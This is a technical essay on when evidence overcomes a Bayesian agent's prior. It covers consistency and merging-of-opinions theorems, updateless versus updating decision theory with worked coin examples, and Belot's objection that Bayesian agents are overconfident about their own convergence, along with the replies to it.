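# When evidence fails to overcome the prior of a Bayesian agent that updates

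## What it means for a prior to wash out

A Bayesian agent holds its beliefs as probabilities. It starts with a prior, the probabilities it assigns before seeing the evidence in question, and conditions the prior on that evidence to get a posterior. Bayes' theorem specifies how to make this update but leaves the choice of prior open, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of the priors. *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025) describes it as the challenge of identifying the norms that govern an agent's credences, or degrees of belief, at the start of an inquiry.

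The Cambridge Machine Learning Group (2021) lists three practical reasons why the models people write down seldom match their beliefs exactly: people struggle to say what they believe, they struggle to express even a clear belief as a probability distribution, and they often settle for a model that keeps the mathematics tractable.

A prior washes out when its influence on an agent's beliefs, predictions or choices vanishes as evidence accumulates. People often argue that the choice of prior hardly matters in the long run, because enough shared evidence outweighs the difference between two agents' priors. Writers on decision theory often contrast Bayesian agents that update with updateless agents, which judge every possible course of conduct by one fixed prior. How sharp that contrast is depends on when the prior washes out, and on whether its influence has to vanish from beliefs, predictions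 or choices.

### One coin, two priors

Suppose a coin has an unknown chance p of landing heads, and two agents, Ada and Ben, watch the same tosses. Ada's prior is Beta(1,1), which spreads probability evenly over every value of p from 0 to 1. Ben's is Beta(20,80), which concentrates probability around 0.2. The density of Beta(a,b) at p is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹.

The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under each candidate value of p. For a particular sequence of n tosses with k heads, it equals pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Conditioning multiplies the prior by the likelihood at every p and rescales the product to make the total probability one. With a Beta(a, b) prior, this only adds to the exponents, so the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n − k). The agent's probability of heads on the next toss is then (a + k)/(a + b + n). Ben therefore reasons as if he had already seen 20 heads in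 100 tosses.

Now let 60% of the tosses land heads.

| Tosses | Heads | Ada's estimate, from Beta(1,1) | Ben's estimate, from Beta(20,80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.583 | 0.236 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 0.600 | 0.564 |
| 100,000 | 60,000 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

Ten tosses barely change Ben's beliefs. Six heads in ten are about 46 times as probable if p is 0.6 as they are if p is 0.2, but Ben's prior curve is about 500 trillion times higher at 0.2 than at 0.6. Every further ten tosses with six heads multiply the likelihood ratio by another 46, and by the ninetieth toss Ben's posterior curve is higher at 0.6 than at 0.2.

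Each estimate is a weighted average of the prior's mean and the observed share of heads. After n tosses, the prior's weight is (a + b)/(a + b + n). For Ben, that weight is 91% after 10 tosses, 9% after 1,000 and 0.1% after 100,000.

### Truth, agreement and action

The table looks like washout by any standard, but at least three different claims hide in it.

In one sense, a prior washes out when the posterior concentrates on the true value as data grow without limit. Statisticians call this consistency. It depends on both the prior and the true value, so the same prior can be consistent for some coins and not for others. Consistency also requires more than a correct estimate. If the coin had been fair, Ada's estimate would have been exactly right before the first toss, even though her probability was still spread across values from 0 to 1.

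Merging of opinions means that two agents come to make the same predictions after seeing the same data. QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions*, which uses a similar coin, measures the remaining disagreement by total variation distance. This is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two agents give to any future event, including events that only an endless run of tosses could settle. By this measure, Ada and Ben disagree for much longer than the table suggests. After 1,000 tosses, their probabilities of heads on the next toss differ by only 0.036. But Ada gives a probability of about 10% that the long-run share of heads is below 0.58, while Ben gives about 86%, because each posterior has narrowed to a standard deviation of roughly 0.015. After 100,000 tosses, the largest gap is still about 0.10.

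QuantEcon ran a simulation with priors Beta(1,8) and Beta(8,1) and a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. Over 600 tosses, the total variation distance between the two distributions fell from 0.99 to 0.23, while the two estimates of the probability of heads ended about 0.01 apart. The distance shrinks more slowly than the gap between the estimates, roughly as 1/√n rather than 1/n, where n is the number of tosses.

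Agents' opinions can also merge without reaching the truth. Suppose two people are both certain that no coin favours heads, and they watch repeated tosses of a coin that does. Both of their posteriors for the probability of heads concentrate just below 0.5, so their predictions converge on the same wrong value.

The closeness of Ada's and Ben's beliefs is a poor guide to whether they will choose the same act, which is what matters for conduct. If each is offered a ticket that pays $1 if the next toss lands heads, each buys when their estimate of the probability of heads exceeds the price in dollars. At a price of 58 cents, Ada buys after 1,000 tosses and Ben declines, although their estimates are close, and Ben keeps declining until about the 1,900th toss. After ten tosses their estimates were much further apart, at 0.583 and 0.236, yet both would have declined at 70 cents and both would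 have bought at 15 cents. They act differently only when the price falls between their estimates.

More data narrow the range of prices at which they disagree about buying a ticket, but don't eliminate it. After 100,000 tosses, they still disagree at 59.98 cents. How much this matters depends on the stakes. Because the true chance is 0.6, refusing a ticket at 58 cents costs Ben two cents on average. If the prize were $1 million and the price $580,000, the same refusal would cost him $20,000 on average.

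### Agents that update and agents that do not

In the betting example, Ben looks at what has happened, works out his posterior and picks the best act according to it. Decision theorists have an alternative, which uses the terms "history" and "policy". A history is everything an agent has observed and done up to a moment. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. "Buy whenever the estimate exceeds the price" and "never buy" are both policies. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) formally defines a history as a string of alternating actions and observations, and a policy as a function from such strings to the next action.

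Write E[U | …] for expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by the agent's probabilities, given whatever stands after the bar. Let h be the actual history, a an act and π a policy. An updating agent picks each act by its expected value under the posterior for its actual history:

a*(h) = the act a that maximises E[U | h, a]

An updateless agent follows the policy with the highest expected value under its fixed prior:

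π* = the policy π that maximises E[U | π], and the act at h is then π*(h)

Both formulas use the same prior, but h appears inside the expectation in the first, while the second uses h only to look up an entry in a plan. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) compares the two kinds of choice in much this form. In the version of updateless decision theory set out in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011), the agent finds its best mapping from inputs to outputs before it considers any input, and as long as it remembers that mapping, it never needs to calculate an expected utility again. Wei Dai first described the theory on the online forum LessWrong, in a post that Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 13 August 2009.

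The standard case in which the two formulas give different answers is a few months older. Vladimir Nesov introduced it in *Counterfactual Mugging*, with a larger reward than the one used here. A stranger tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the stranger asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the stranger gives the agent $1,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The stranger predicts this without error and never lies. The game is played once.

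Suppose the coin lands tails and the stranger asks for the money. For the updating agent, the posterior probability of heads is now zero. Paying has an expected value of −$100 and refusing $0, so it refuses. The updateless agent compares policies under the prior, where heads and tails each have probability one half:

paying when asked: ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450

refusing when asked: $0

The agent hands over $100 even though it is certain that the coin landed tails and it gets nothing back. It pays because its prior gave heads a probability of one half, and no further evidence about the toss would reduce that figure in the calculation. Ben's 100 imaginary tosses, by contrast, had almost no influence once enough real ones came in.

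The updating agent would have agreed to pay if offered a binding contract before the toss. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* makes this point about agents that follow either of the two leading decision theories: causal decision theory, which values an act by what it causes, and evidential decision theory, which values an act by what it indicates. These agents see the merit of agreeing in advance but refuse to pay once asked.

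The split comes from whether a theory updates, not from the disagreement between those two theories. MacDermott and colleagues classified six decision theories by how they treat causation and whether they update, then tested them on a related problem. An agent sees two transparent boxes. The first contains $1,000, and the second contains $1 million if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. Agents following any of the three theories that update take both boxes, while agents following any of the three updateless theories take only the second.

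Both changes in the updateless formula are necessary. An agent that compares whole policies but conditions on having been asked still finds that paying loses $100. An agent that ignores the observation but chooses one act at a time can fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from LessWrong, an agent sees the result of a coin toss and chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing if its answer differs from the one it would have given had the coin landed the other way. An agent following the first version of Dai's theory could choose $10, depending on its prior about what it would have answered after the other result, while an agent that chooses a whole policy gets the $20.

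People usually describe the updating agent's prior as temporary, because it governs early choices and then gives way to the evidence, and the updateless agent's prior as permanent. The main question here is whether the updating agent's prior does give way. Calling the updateless agent's prior permanent also needs some care, because that agent still responds to evidence, in whatever way its prior judged best. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, wrote in a comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that learning, for such an agent, is reacting to new information as its past self would have wanted. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) remark in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that choosing a policy and choosing an act in light of one's observations often give the same result. According to an entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI alignment, the two methods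 give different results only on some problems, and updateless theories are built for cases where the payoff depends on what the agent would have done if it had observed something else.

*Open-minded updatelessness* proposes a variant in which the prior is less than permanent. When an agent becomes aware of possibilities it had never conceived of, it writes a new prior that includes them, then follows the policy it should have adopted at the outset according to that new prior. This replaces the prior, whereas conditioning can only redistribute probability among possibilities the agent already had in mind.

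### Three views of washout

Mathematicians have proved theorems about when posteriors converge to the truth and when opinions merge. The literature contains three views of what these theorems achieve.

One view is that convergence theorems show priors to be harmless. *Essays on Learning and Induction* defends conditioning as a good method of learning on the ground that it guarantees convergence to the truth and washes out priors as observations accumulate. A second view is that the theorems promise too little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology* records the worry that merging theorems may not do what subjective Bayesians, who place few limits on an agent's choice of prior, need them to do. A third view is that lasting dependence on the prior is no defect, because an agent has nothing better to act on than its own probabilities. Soto's *Updatelessness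 doesn't solve most problems* criticises updatelessness but grants that it is exactly right for someone who has a prior and simply wants to maximise expected value according to it.

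## The case that evidence overcomes the prior

The argument that evidence overcomes the prior is clearest when an agent considers only a finite list of hypotheses. Savage (1972) worked through this case in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. He held that probabilities are one person's degrees of belief, so he needed to explain to his critics how people with different priors could come to agree.

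### A finite list of hypotheses

Suppose that exactly one hypothesis on the list is true, that each assigns a probability to every possible observation, and that the observations are independent under each. Take two of the hypotheses, B₁ and B₂. By Bayes' theorem, after n observations,

posterior odds of B₁ against B₂ = prior odds × R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

where each R is the probability of one observation under B₁ divided by its probability under B₂. The prior enters once, as a fixed factor, while every observation adds a new factor.

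Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If B₁ is true, each log R has the average value

I = Σ P(x | B₁) log [P(x | B₁) / P(x | B₂)]

where the sum runs over the possible observations x. Savage called this quantity information, and it now usually goes by the name Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is positive unless B₁ and B₂ give every observation the same probability. To see why, note that the average of 1/R under B₁ is Σ P(x | B₂), which is 1. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so log(1/R) averages at most log 1 = 0, and log R averages at least 0. It averages exactly 0 only if R never varies.

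The law of large numbers implies that, for any small ε above zero, the probability that the product of the ratios exceeds eⁿ⁽ᴵ⁻ᵋ⁾ tends to 1 as n grows. The odds in favour of the truth therefore grow exponentially.

For a coin whose chance of heads is either 0.6 or 0.2, with 0.6 the truth, I is about 0.38. The odds in favor of 0.6 therefore typically grow by a factor of about 46 every ten tosses, the same rate that eventually moved Ben. Someone who starts at a million to one against 0.6 typically reaches even odds after about 36 tosses. Starting at a billion to one takes about 54 tosses, and starting at a trillion to one takes about 72, so making the initial odds a thousand times worse adds only about 18 tosses.

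Savage concluded that a person with abundant relevant data is almost certain to become highly convinced of the truth, and knows this in advance. He noted two exceptions. A hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the data, and no amount of data can separate two hypotheses that give every observation the same probability. He also concluded that two people whose opinions are not extreme are almost sure to end up with similar opinions, though he stressed that they would not be identical.

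The argument extends to a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. Diaconis and Freedman (1986) state in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* that a prior is consistent for a given coin if and only if it assigns positive probability to every open interval around the true chance. Ada's and Ben's priors both meet this condition for every coin that can land either way. In smooth models with finitely many parameters, the corresponding condition is that the truth lies in the support of the prior, the smallest closed set to which the prior assigns probability one.

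### Doob's theorem

Joseph Doob's 1949 theorem is much more general, because the unknown parameter θ can be a number, a curve or a whole probability distribution. Suppose θ is drawn at random from the agent's prior, the observations are then drawn independently from a distribution P_θ, and different parameters give different distributions. Then, with probability one, the posterior concentrates on the true θ, and the agent's estimate of any quantity g(θ) with a finite expectation converges to the right value.

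Doob published little more than an outline of a proof, and *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) fills in the details. Let Mₙ be the agent's estimate of g(θ) after n observations. The agent expects its next estimate, Mₙ₊₁, to equal Mₙ on average, because an agent that expected its estimate to rise would already have raised it. This makes the sequence of estimates a martingale, so Doob's martingale convergence theorem implies that, with probability one, Mₙ converges to the estimate the agent would make if it could see the infinite sequence of data. This step does not guarantee that the estimate is correct.

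Identification, the condition that no two parameters have the same distribution, ensures that the agent's estimates converge to the true value. By the law of large numbers, the long-run share of observations that fall in any given set equals that set's probability under P_θ. Countably many such shares are enough to recover P_θ, and P_θ determines θ because the model is identified. An agent with the infinite sequence would therefore know θ, so the limit of its estimates must be g(θ). If two parameters had the same distribution, the estimates would still converge, but possibly to a prior-weighted average of two values.

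The theorem does not cover a set of parameter values with prior probability zero. Miller argues in its defence that a well-chosen prior can make this set small. If the model has finitely many parameters and the prior density is positive everywhere, the set has zero volume. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) also treats the set as small in such models.

### Why predictions merge

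In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem that compares two agents with each other, rather than one agent with the truth as Doob's theorem does. It requires neither a parameter nor independent observations. According to Parmigiani's talk *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* (2012), the result is that rational agents who are "not too opinionated" will agree, given enough common data.

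The exact condition is absolute continuity. Let P and Q be two agents' probabilities over infinite sequences of observations, and suppose Q gives probability zero to every event that P does. Then, with probability one according to Q, the total variation distance between the agents' predictions for the whole future falls to zero. If P also gives probability zero to every event that Q does, both agents are certain that their predictions will merge.

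QuantEcon proves this with a likelihood ratio. Let Q be Ada's probabilities and P be Ben's. Let Zₙ be the prior probability of the results of the first n tosses under Q, divided by their prior probability under P.

1. By Ben's probabilities, Zₙ is a martingale. Absolute continuity ensures that there is also a final ratio Z for the entire sequence, and that Zₙ is Ben's expectation of Z after n tosses. The convergence theorem used in Doob's proof then takes Zₙ to Z.
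2. Ada is certain that Z is finite and above zero. Ben gives probability zero to an infinite ratio, so by absolute continuity she does too. She also gives probability zero to the set of sequences on which the ratio of her probability to his is zero.
3. Conditioning divides out the past. For any continuation of the tosses, the ratio of Ada's posterior probability to Ben's is Z/Zₙ. The total variation distance between their predictions is therefore Ben's expectation of |Z − Zₙ|, given the tosses so far, divided by 2Zₙ. The expectation goes to zero while Zₙ approaches a positive number, so the distance goes to zero.

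For Ada and Ben, Z is the ratio of their prior densities at the long-run share of heads. If that share is 0.6, Z is about 50 trillion. They never agree on how probable the observed tosses were, but the ratio between the probabilities they assign to those tosses settles near Z, and from then on each new toss is about equally surprising to both.

Without absolute continuity, the ratio may never settle. If one agent is certain that the chance of heads is 0.30 and another is certain that it is 0.75, their predictions for the next toss stay 0.45 apart forever, and the distance between their predictions for the whole future stays at 1, its maximum.

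It isn't enough either for two agents to agree on which finite runs of data are possible. For example, two agents might both expect independent, normally distributed measurements with a standard deviation of 1, but one expects every measurement to have mean 0 and the other expects the mth to have mean 2/√m. Their predictions for the next measurement grow closer, but the whole-future distance stays at 1. This is because the squared differences between the means add up to infinity, so an endless record would show for certain which agent was right. If the second agent expects means of 2/m instead, the squares have a finite sum and the predictions merge. Shizuo Kakutani proved the general rule in 1948.

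Q can also be the process that really generates the data. An agent's predictions then merge with the truth if the agent gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability in reality. Savage's finite case meets this condition whenever the true hypothesis has positive prior probability. Ada's prior doesn't meet it for a coin whose chance of heads is exactly 0.6. The long-run share of heads will certainly be 0.6, but she spreads her probability so evenly that no single value gets any. Her predictions for the next toss still converge to 0.6, but her predictions for the whole future remain at distance 1 from the truth. For the same reason, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem can't show that Ada and Ben will agree about this coin, so a different theorem is needed to show that.

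### How the prior fades in smooth models

*Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) traces the first consistency result to Pierre-Simon Laplace. His 1774 work also began the line of results now named after Sergei Bernstein and Richard von Mises. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem applies to smooth models with a fixed, finite number of parameters that the data identify. The true parameter value must not lie on the edge of the permitted range, and the prior density must be continuous and positive at that value.

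Under these conditions, the total variation distance between the posterior and a certain normal distribution goes to zero. With one parameter, this distribution is centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the data most probable, and has variance 1/(nJ). Here J is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply a single observation distinguishes neighbouring values of the parameter. For the coin, the centre is the observed share of heads and the variance is p(1 − p)/n. Neither the centre nor the variance depends on the prior, so the posteriors of any two agents who meet the conditions end up close to the same distribution, and hence to each other.

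A short calculation shows how fast the prior's effect shrinks. The logarithm of the posterior is the log prior plus the log likelihood, up to a constant. Near its peak, the log likelihood is approximately a parabola with curvature nJ, since each observation contributes about J. The log prior does not change with n, and over the narrow range that still matters it is nearly a straight line with some slope s. Adding a line to a parabola leaves the curvature alone and moves the peak by

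s / (nJ)

After n observations, the prior shifts the centre of the posterior by an amount proportional to 1/n. The posterior's width shrinks more slowly, as 1/√n, so the shift tends to zero relative to the width as n grows.

For Ben, the slope of the log prior at 0.6 is about −166 and J is about 4.2, so the shift is roughly −40/n. After 1,000 tosses, his estimate is 0.036 too low, compared with 0.040 under the formula. After 100,000 tosses, the formula and the exact posterior both give an error of 0.0004.

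Diaconis and Freedman agree that in smooth problems with few parameters, picking a prior for mathematical convenience can't lead to disaster, because the data swamp its details. They don't extend this assurance to models with very many or infinitely many parameters, where some priors are inconsistent.

### Agreement about the near future

Predictions for the whole future cover events that nobody will ever observe. In 1994 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied a less demanding standard, weak merging, which covers only events a bounded number of steps ahead, such as the next toss or the next ten. Ada's predictions merge weakly with the truth about a coin whose chance is 0.6. The predictions of the two agents who expected means of 0 and 2/√m also merge weakly with each other.

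Many decisions depend only on predictions over a limited period. If a bet pays out within ten tosses, predictions about the eleventh don't affect its expected value. Kalai and Lehrer applied merging results to games that the same players repeat indefinitely. They showed that rational players eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone, if the equilibrium play is absolutely continuous with respect to the players' beliefs.

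Ray Solomonoff had proved a related result in 1978 for a prior that gives positive weight to every computable process, meaning every process whose probabilities a program could calculate. If any such process generates a sequence of zeros and ones, the prior's predictions for the next digit converge to the true probabilities with probability one. No program can compute this prior exactly, but it strengthens the case for washout because an agent that used it would not have to guess in advance which computable process it faced.

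A result that holds with probability one doesn't specify the sequences on which it fails. In *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures*, Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2026) use Martin-Löf randomness to answer this question for computable priors on sequences of zeros and ones that give every finite string positive probability. Roughly, a sequence is Martin-Löf random relative to a prior if it passes every test of typicality under that prior that a program could carry out.

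Their main theorem is that a sequence is random relative to a prior ν exactly when ν merges weakly, along that sequence, with every computable prior μ that starts sufficiently close to ν. Merging here means that the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the two priors' predictions for the next digit have a finite sum over the whole sequence, so they tend to zero. The priors start sufficiently close if the expected value, under ν, of the logarithm of the ratio of ν's probability to μ's for the data so far stays bounded as the data grow. If the bound must also be computable, the same equivalence holds for Schnorr randomness, which is somewhat less strict.

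Suppose one agent is certain that a coin is fair, while a second gives that hypothesis probability one half and gives the other half to endless alternation between heads and tails. These priors are close enough for the theorem to apply, because the first agent never gives a run of tosses more than twice the probability that the second gives it. On a typical sequence of fair tosses, the alternation soon breaks and the second agent comes to agree with the first. The exception occurs if the coin alternates forever, because the second agent then grows more certain of the next toss while the first keeps giving heads a probability of 50%. But endless alternation has probability zero under the first agent's prior, and it fails an obvious test of randomness.

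Huttegger and colleagues interpret the random sequences as a precise expression of a prior's inductive assumptions. On this interpretation, merging with every nearby prior means that the data satisfy those assumptions. They defend merging results as an answer to the charge that Bayesian conclusions are arbitrary, but grant that the closeness conditions require agents to share some basic assumptions about the process they observe.

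### Consistency as agreement

Consistency seems to presuppose a true parameter for the posterior to converge to. Savage and Bruno de Finetti, another founder of subjective Bayesianism, rejected objective probability models, so it is not obvious why they should care about consistency. Diaconis and Freedman answer with their Theorem 3, which restates consistency entirely in terms of what Bayesians believe about one another. A prior is consistent at every parameter value if and only if every other Bayesian, whatever their prior, is certain that their predictions will merge with those of an agent who holds it.

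The theorem requires each parameter to correspond to one distribution, and small changes in either to produce small changes in the other. It also uses a weaker kind of merging than merging in total variation. Roughly, the agents' expectations must converge for every bounded quantity that depends continuously on future data.

The proof in one direction starts with an agent, Ada, whose prior is consistent everywhere. Her posterior will concentrate on the true parameter whatever it is, so any other Bayesian is certain that this will happen. By Doob's theorem, this second Bayesian is also certain that their own posterior will concentrate on the true parameter. Both sets of predictions therefore approach the same distribution. The proof in the other direction uses a second Bayesian who is already certain of a particular parameter value and whose predictions never change. If Ada's predictions merge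 with that person's whenever the value is correct, then her posterior must concentrate on it. Repeating this for every possible value shows that her prior is consistent everywhere.

One person can be certain that two people will come to agree while the other is certain that they won't. Someone who is convinced that a coin is exactly fair is certain that Ada's predictions will approach 0.5. Ada gives probability zero to a chance of exactly 0.5, so she is certain that they will never agree. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem doesn't apply to this pair in either direction, but Theorem 3 does.

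### What the theorems assume

The case for washout rests on five assumptions, and each dispute about it concerns at least one of them.

- The prior reaches the truth. Savage needs a positive probability on the true hypothesis, Blackwell and Dubins need absolute continuity, and the Bernstein–von Mises theorem needs a positive density at the true value.
- The data discriminate between the hypotheses. If two hypotheses give every observation the same probability, Savage's I is zero, the odds between them never move, and the second step of Doob's proof fails.
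- The data are unlimited. All of these results describe what happens as the number of observations grows without end. Savage himself pointed out that for any programme of observation fixed in advance, however extensive, some pairs of people with unremarkable opinions can't expect it to bring them close together.
- The agents agree on what the data mean. In Savage's argument, everyone uses the same probability for each observation under each hypothesis. Blackwell and Dubins allow more disagreement, but their agents still have to condition on the same record of what happened.
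- The data arrive whatever the agent does. The coin keeps landing whether or not Ben buys a ticket, and none of his choices can cut off the tosses that would correct him.

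## Whether certainty of one's own convergence shows anything

Doob's theorem and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem both hold "with probability one", where the probability is the agent's own. An agent that is certain a coin lands heads exactly a third of the time is also certain that its beliefs will converge to the truth, because it thinks they are already true. If the coin is fair, no number of tosses will correct the agent. Michael Nielsen's *Essays on Learning and Induction* traces this objection to the philosophers Clark Glymour (1980) and John Earman (1992), who complained that the theorems establish only what Bayesian agents expect of themselves.

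Nielsen proves that an agent's probabilities converge under every possible course of evidence only if the prior probabilities of the things it learns never become arbitrarily small. Coin tossing soon violates this condition, because any particular sequence of 100 fair tosses has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. To guarantee convergence whatever it learns, an agent would need a positive lower bound on the prior probability of every possible proposition. If that bound were 1/100, the agent could distinguish at most 100 possibilities.

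The objection has little force for some questions. Ada's prior is consistent for every chance that a coin might have, so her posterior is certain to converge to the true chance by the coin's own probabilities as well as by hers. This result depends on her model, in which tosses are independent and the chance never changes, but hardly on her prior. The objection has more force for questions about the infinite sequence itself, where she has no such model of the data. Belot (2013) uses questions of this kind to argue against Bayesianism in *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride).

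### Large sets with probability zero

Belot uses topology to judge the size of sets of infinite strings of zeros and ones. The topology depends only on which strings agree for a long time before they differ. A set is nowhere dense if every finite string can be extended to a longer finite string that no member of the set begins with. A meagre set is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets, and the complement of a meagre set is called residual. Belot calls a property typical if the strings that have it form a residual set.

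An equivalent definition of a meagre set uses a game. Two players build an infinite string of digits by taking turns adding a block of any finite length. The second player tries to keep the resulting string out of a given set. The set is meagre exactly when the second player has a strategy that always works.

A set can have probability one and still be topologically small. By the law of large numbers, a fair coin gives probability one to the set of strings in which the share of ones tends to one half. But this set is meagre, because the second player can stop the share from settling by adding, on each turn, enough ones to bring it near 1 and then enough zeros to bring it near 0.

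### An open-minded agent that never stops changing its mind

Suppose an agent, Cara, sees a string one digit at a time and wants to know whether the 1s eventually stop. Let S be the hypothesis that they do. No finite run of digits can settle the question, since a 1 could always appear later, even after a long stretch without any.

Cara gives S a probability of one half, and gives the other half to a fair coin producing every digit. If S is true, she thinks the last one is at place N with probability 1/2ᴺ⁺¹, where N = 0 means that there are no ones at all, and that the digits before it are fair tosses. After n digits, with the latest one at place m, Bayes' theorem gives

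odds of S against the fair coin = 2ⁿ⁻²ᵐ + 1/2ⁿ⁺¹

The second term soon becomes negligible, so Cara starts to favour S when the run of zeros since the latest 1 is as long as the sequence before it.

Suppose Cara now sees a string with ones at places 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and zeros everywhere else. After nine digits, her odds for S are about 128 to 1. The one at place 10 cuts them to about 1 to 700. By place 99 they reach 2⁷⁹, or about 600 billion trillion, to 1, and the next digit cuts them to less than 1 in 10²⁹. The ones never stop, so S is false, yet Cara comes close to certainty that S is true infinitely many times. Belot says that such a string flummoxes the agent.

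Cara's prior gives probability 0 to her being misled infinitely often. If S is true, her odds for it rise without limit after the last 1. If the coin is producing the digits, she is misled only when every digit from place m + 1 to place 2m is 0, which has probability 1/2ᵐ. These probabilities have a finite sum, so the probability that this happens infinitely often is 0. In the topological sense, however, the strings that mislead her infinitely often are typical. The second player in the game can always produce such a string by adding, on each turn, as many 0s as there are digits so far, and then a 1.

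Other priors share this feature. Belot calls a prior open-minded about a hypothesis if, whatever the agent has seen, some continuation would raise the hypothesis's probability to at least one half and another would push it below. He considers hypotheses that, like S, cover a countable set of strings and remain in doubt after any finite run. Other examples are that the string is periodic, or that it is the binary expansion of a rational number. He proves that, for any such hypothesis, each open-minded prior is flummoxed by a residual set of strings. Closed-minded priors fail too, since no prior gets the right answer on every string.

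### The charge of arrogance

Belot objects that a Bayesian agent must give its own failure probability zero, however hard the question. He does not object to the failure itself, since any rule for guessing the answer from finite runs fails on a residual set of strings if further data can always change its guess. The agent can admit that it may never discover whether a coin is a nickel or a dime by watching it land, because the tosses carry no information about that. But it must be as confident of finding the answer to Cara's question as it would be of finding the bias of an ordinary coin.

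Choosing a different prior doesn't help. Cara could spread a little probability over strings on which she would have failed, but the new prior would fail on infinitely many others and give them probability zero. She would still be certain that the prior she holds will succeed, though she could doubt any other.

Belot considers two replies a Bayesian might make. The first is to dismiss the strings that defeat a prior as sceptical fantasies, like the hypothesis that a demon controls the senses. But observation eventually rules out every wrong string, whereas it can't rule out the demon. The second is to forbid open-minded priors for such questions. Belot responds with the example of a physical system that is probably chaotic but might be periodic, with a very complicated period. It would be odd if rationality required an observer to hold that some finite record could settle permanently whether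 the system is periodic.

Forbidding open-mindedness would also leave a related problem unsolved. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability of snow each day. On the days when the forecast is at least 50%, the average forecast should match the share of those days with snow, and likewise for the days when it is lower. Every Bayesian forecaster is certain of achieving this in the long run, yet each fails on a residual set of weather records, because any finite record can be extended with enough days on which it snows exactly when the forecaster thought snow less likely than not.

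### Whether the topological standard is too strict

Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018) argue in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* that Belot's own standard is extreme. They take him to require that an agent never give probability one to a meagre set or, more strongly, that it give every meagre set probability zero. The weaker requirement rules out believing that a coin is fair. The stronger one would oblige everybody to be certain, before seeing any data, that the share of ones never settles. No ordinary prior meets even the weaker requirement because, as Belot notes, every ordinary prior gives probability zero to some residual set, and therefore probability one to its meagre complement.

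Nielsen and Stewart argue in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* that this reply treats Belot as requiring modesty, when he asks only that it be permitted. Belot objects that Bayesianism forbids a reasonable modesty, so he needs only the claim that an agent may sometimes give positive probability to failing on a residual set. That claim still allows another person to be certain that a coin is fair, so on this reading the absurd consequences that Cisewski and colleagues derive do not count against his argument.

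The weaker argument still needs a reason to think that topological size bears on what it is reasonable to believe, and Nielsen and Stewart say that Belot's defenders have yet to supply one. Cara's case gives some reason to doubt that they can. An agent who rules S out from the start, and expects only a fair coin, is wrong about S on a countable set of strings, which is as small as an infinite set can be. Cara took S seriously and as a result fails on a residual set. If the size of the failure set measured arrogance, Cara would count as more arrogant than the agent who ruled S out.

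### Giving up countable additivity

The convergence theorems rely on countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an endless list of mutually exclusive events occurs equals the sum of their probabilities. De Finetti rejected it as a general requirement. He imagined a fair lottery with one ticket for every integer. The rule requires the tickets' probabilities to sum to one, but equal probabilities would sum to either zero or infinity. De Finetti thought a reasonable person could still consider the lottery fair, and he accepted only finite additivity, which applies the rule to finite lists. In *Bayesian Humility*, Elga (2016) argues that Belot's charge has no force against Bayesians who do the same, because they are free to doubt that their opinions will converge.

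Hanti Lin's *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* describes a scientist who examines ravens one by one to find out whether all ravens are black, and who assumes that a raven of another colour, if there is one, would eventually turn up. Suppose the scientist gives probability one half to "all black" and spreads the other half evenly over the possible positions of the first exception, as in de Finetti's lottery, so that each position has probability zero. A million black ravens then rule out a million positions, but those positions had a total probability of zero, so the probability of "all black" doesn't change. If all ravens are black, it stays at one half forever. The scientist therefore gives probability one half to never learning the answer.

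Elga's approach can satisfy stronger demands for modesty. Nielsen and Stewart show that an agent can take any probabilities for finite runs of digits and extend them, using finite additivity alone, so that every residual set has probability one. One such agent gives every finite run the probability it would have if the digits came from tossing a fair coin, yet is certain that the share of ones never converges.

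That agent's modesty would make no difference to any bet that pays out after a finite number of tosses. Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Credences*, take a similar point further. They call an agent's credences deceptive when evidence drives them to certainty in a falsehood. In Elga's own example, the agent gives probability one to being deceived about the hypothesis that the long-run share of ones is 0.9. But the agent cannot tell becoming certain of a falsehood from becoming certain of a truth. If every string leads to certainty one way or the other, the agent acts on whichever certainty it reaches, and the probability it gave to deception never affects a decision. Gong and colleagues show that some of Nielsen and Stewart's priors have the same defect. Others make it impossible to learn about an unobserved quantity, such as a coin's bias, in all the familiar statistical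 models.

Their criticism does not cover every finitely additive prior. The scientist stuck at one half is not deceived, and would turn down a bet at long odds that all ravens are black, whereas an agent with a countably additive prior would eventually take it. This modesty does affect conduct, but by preventing the scientist from learning anything from black ravens.

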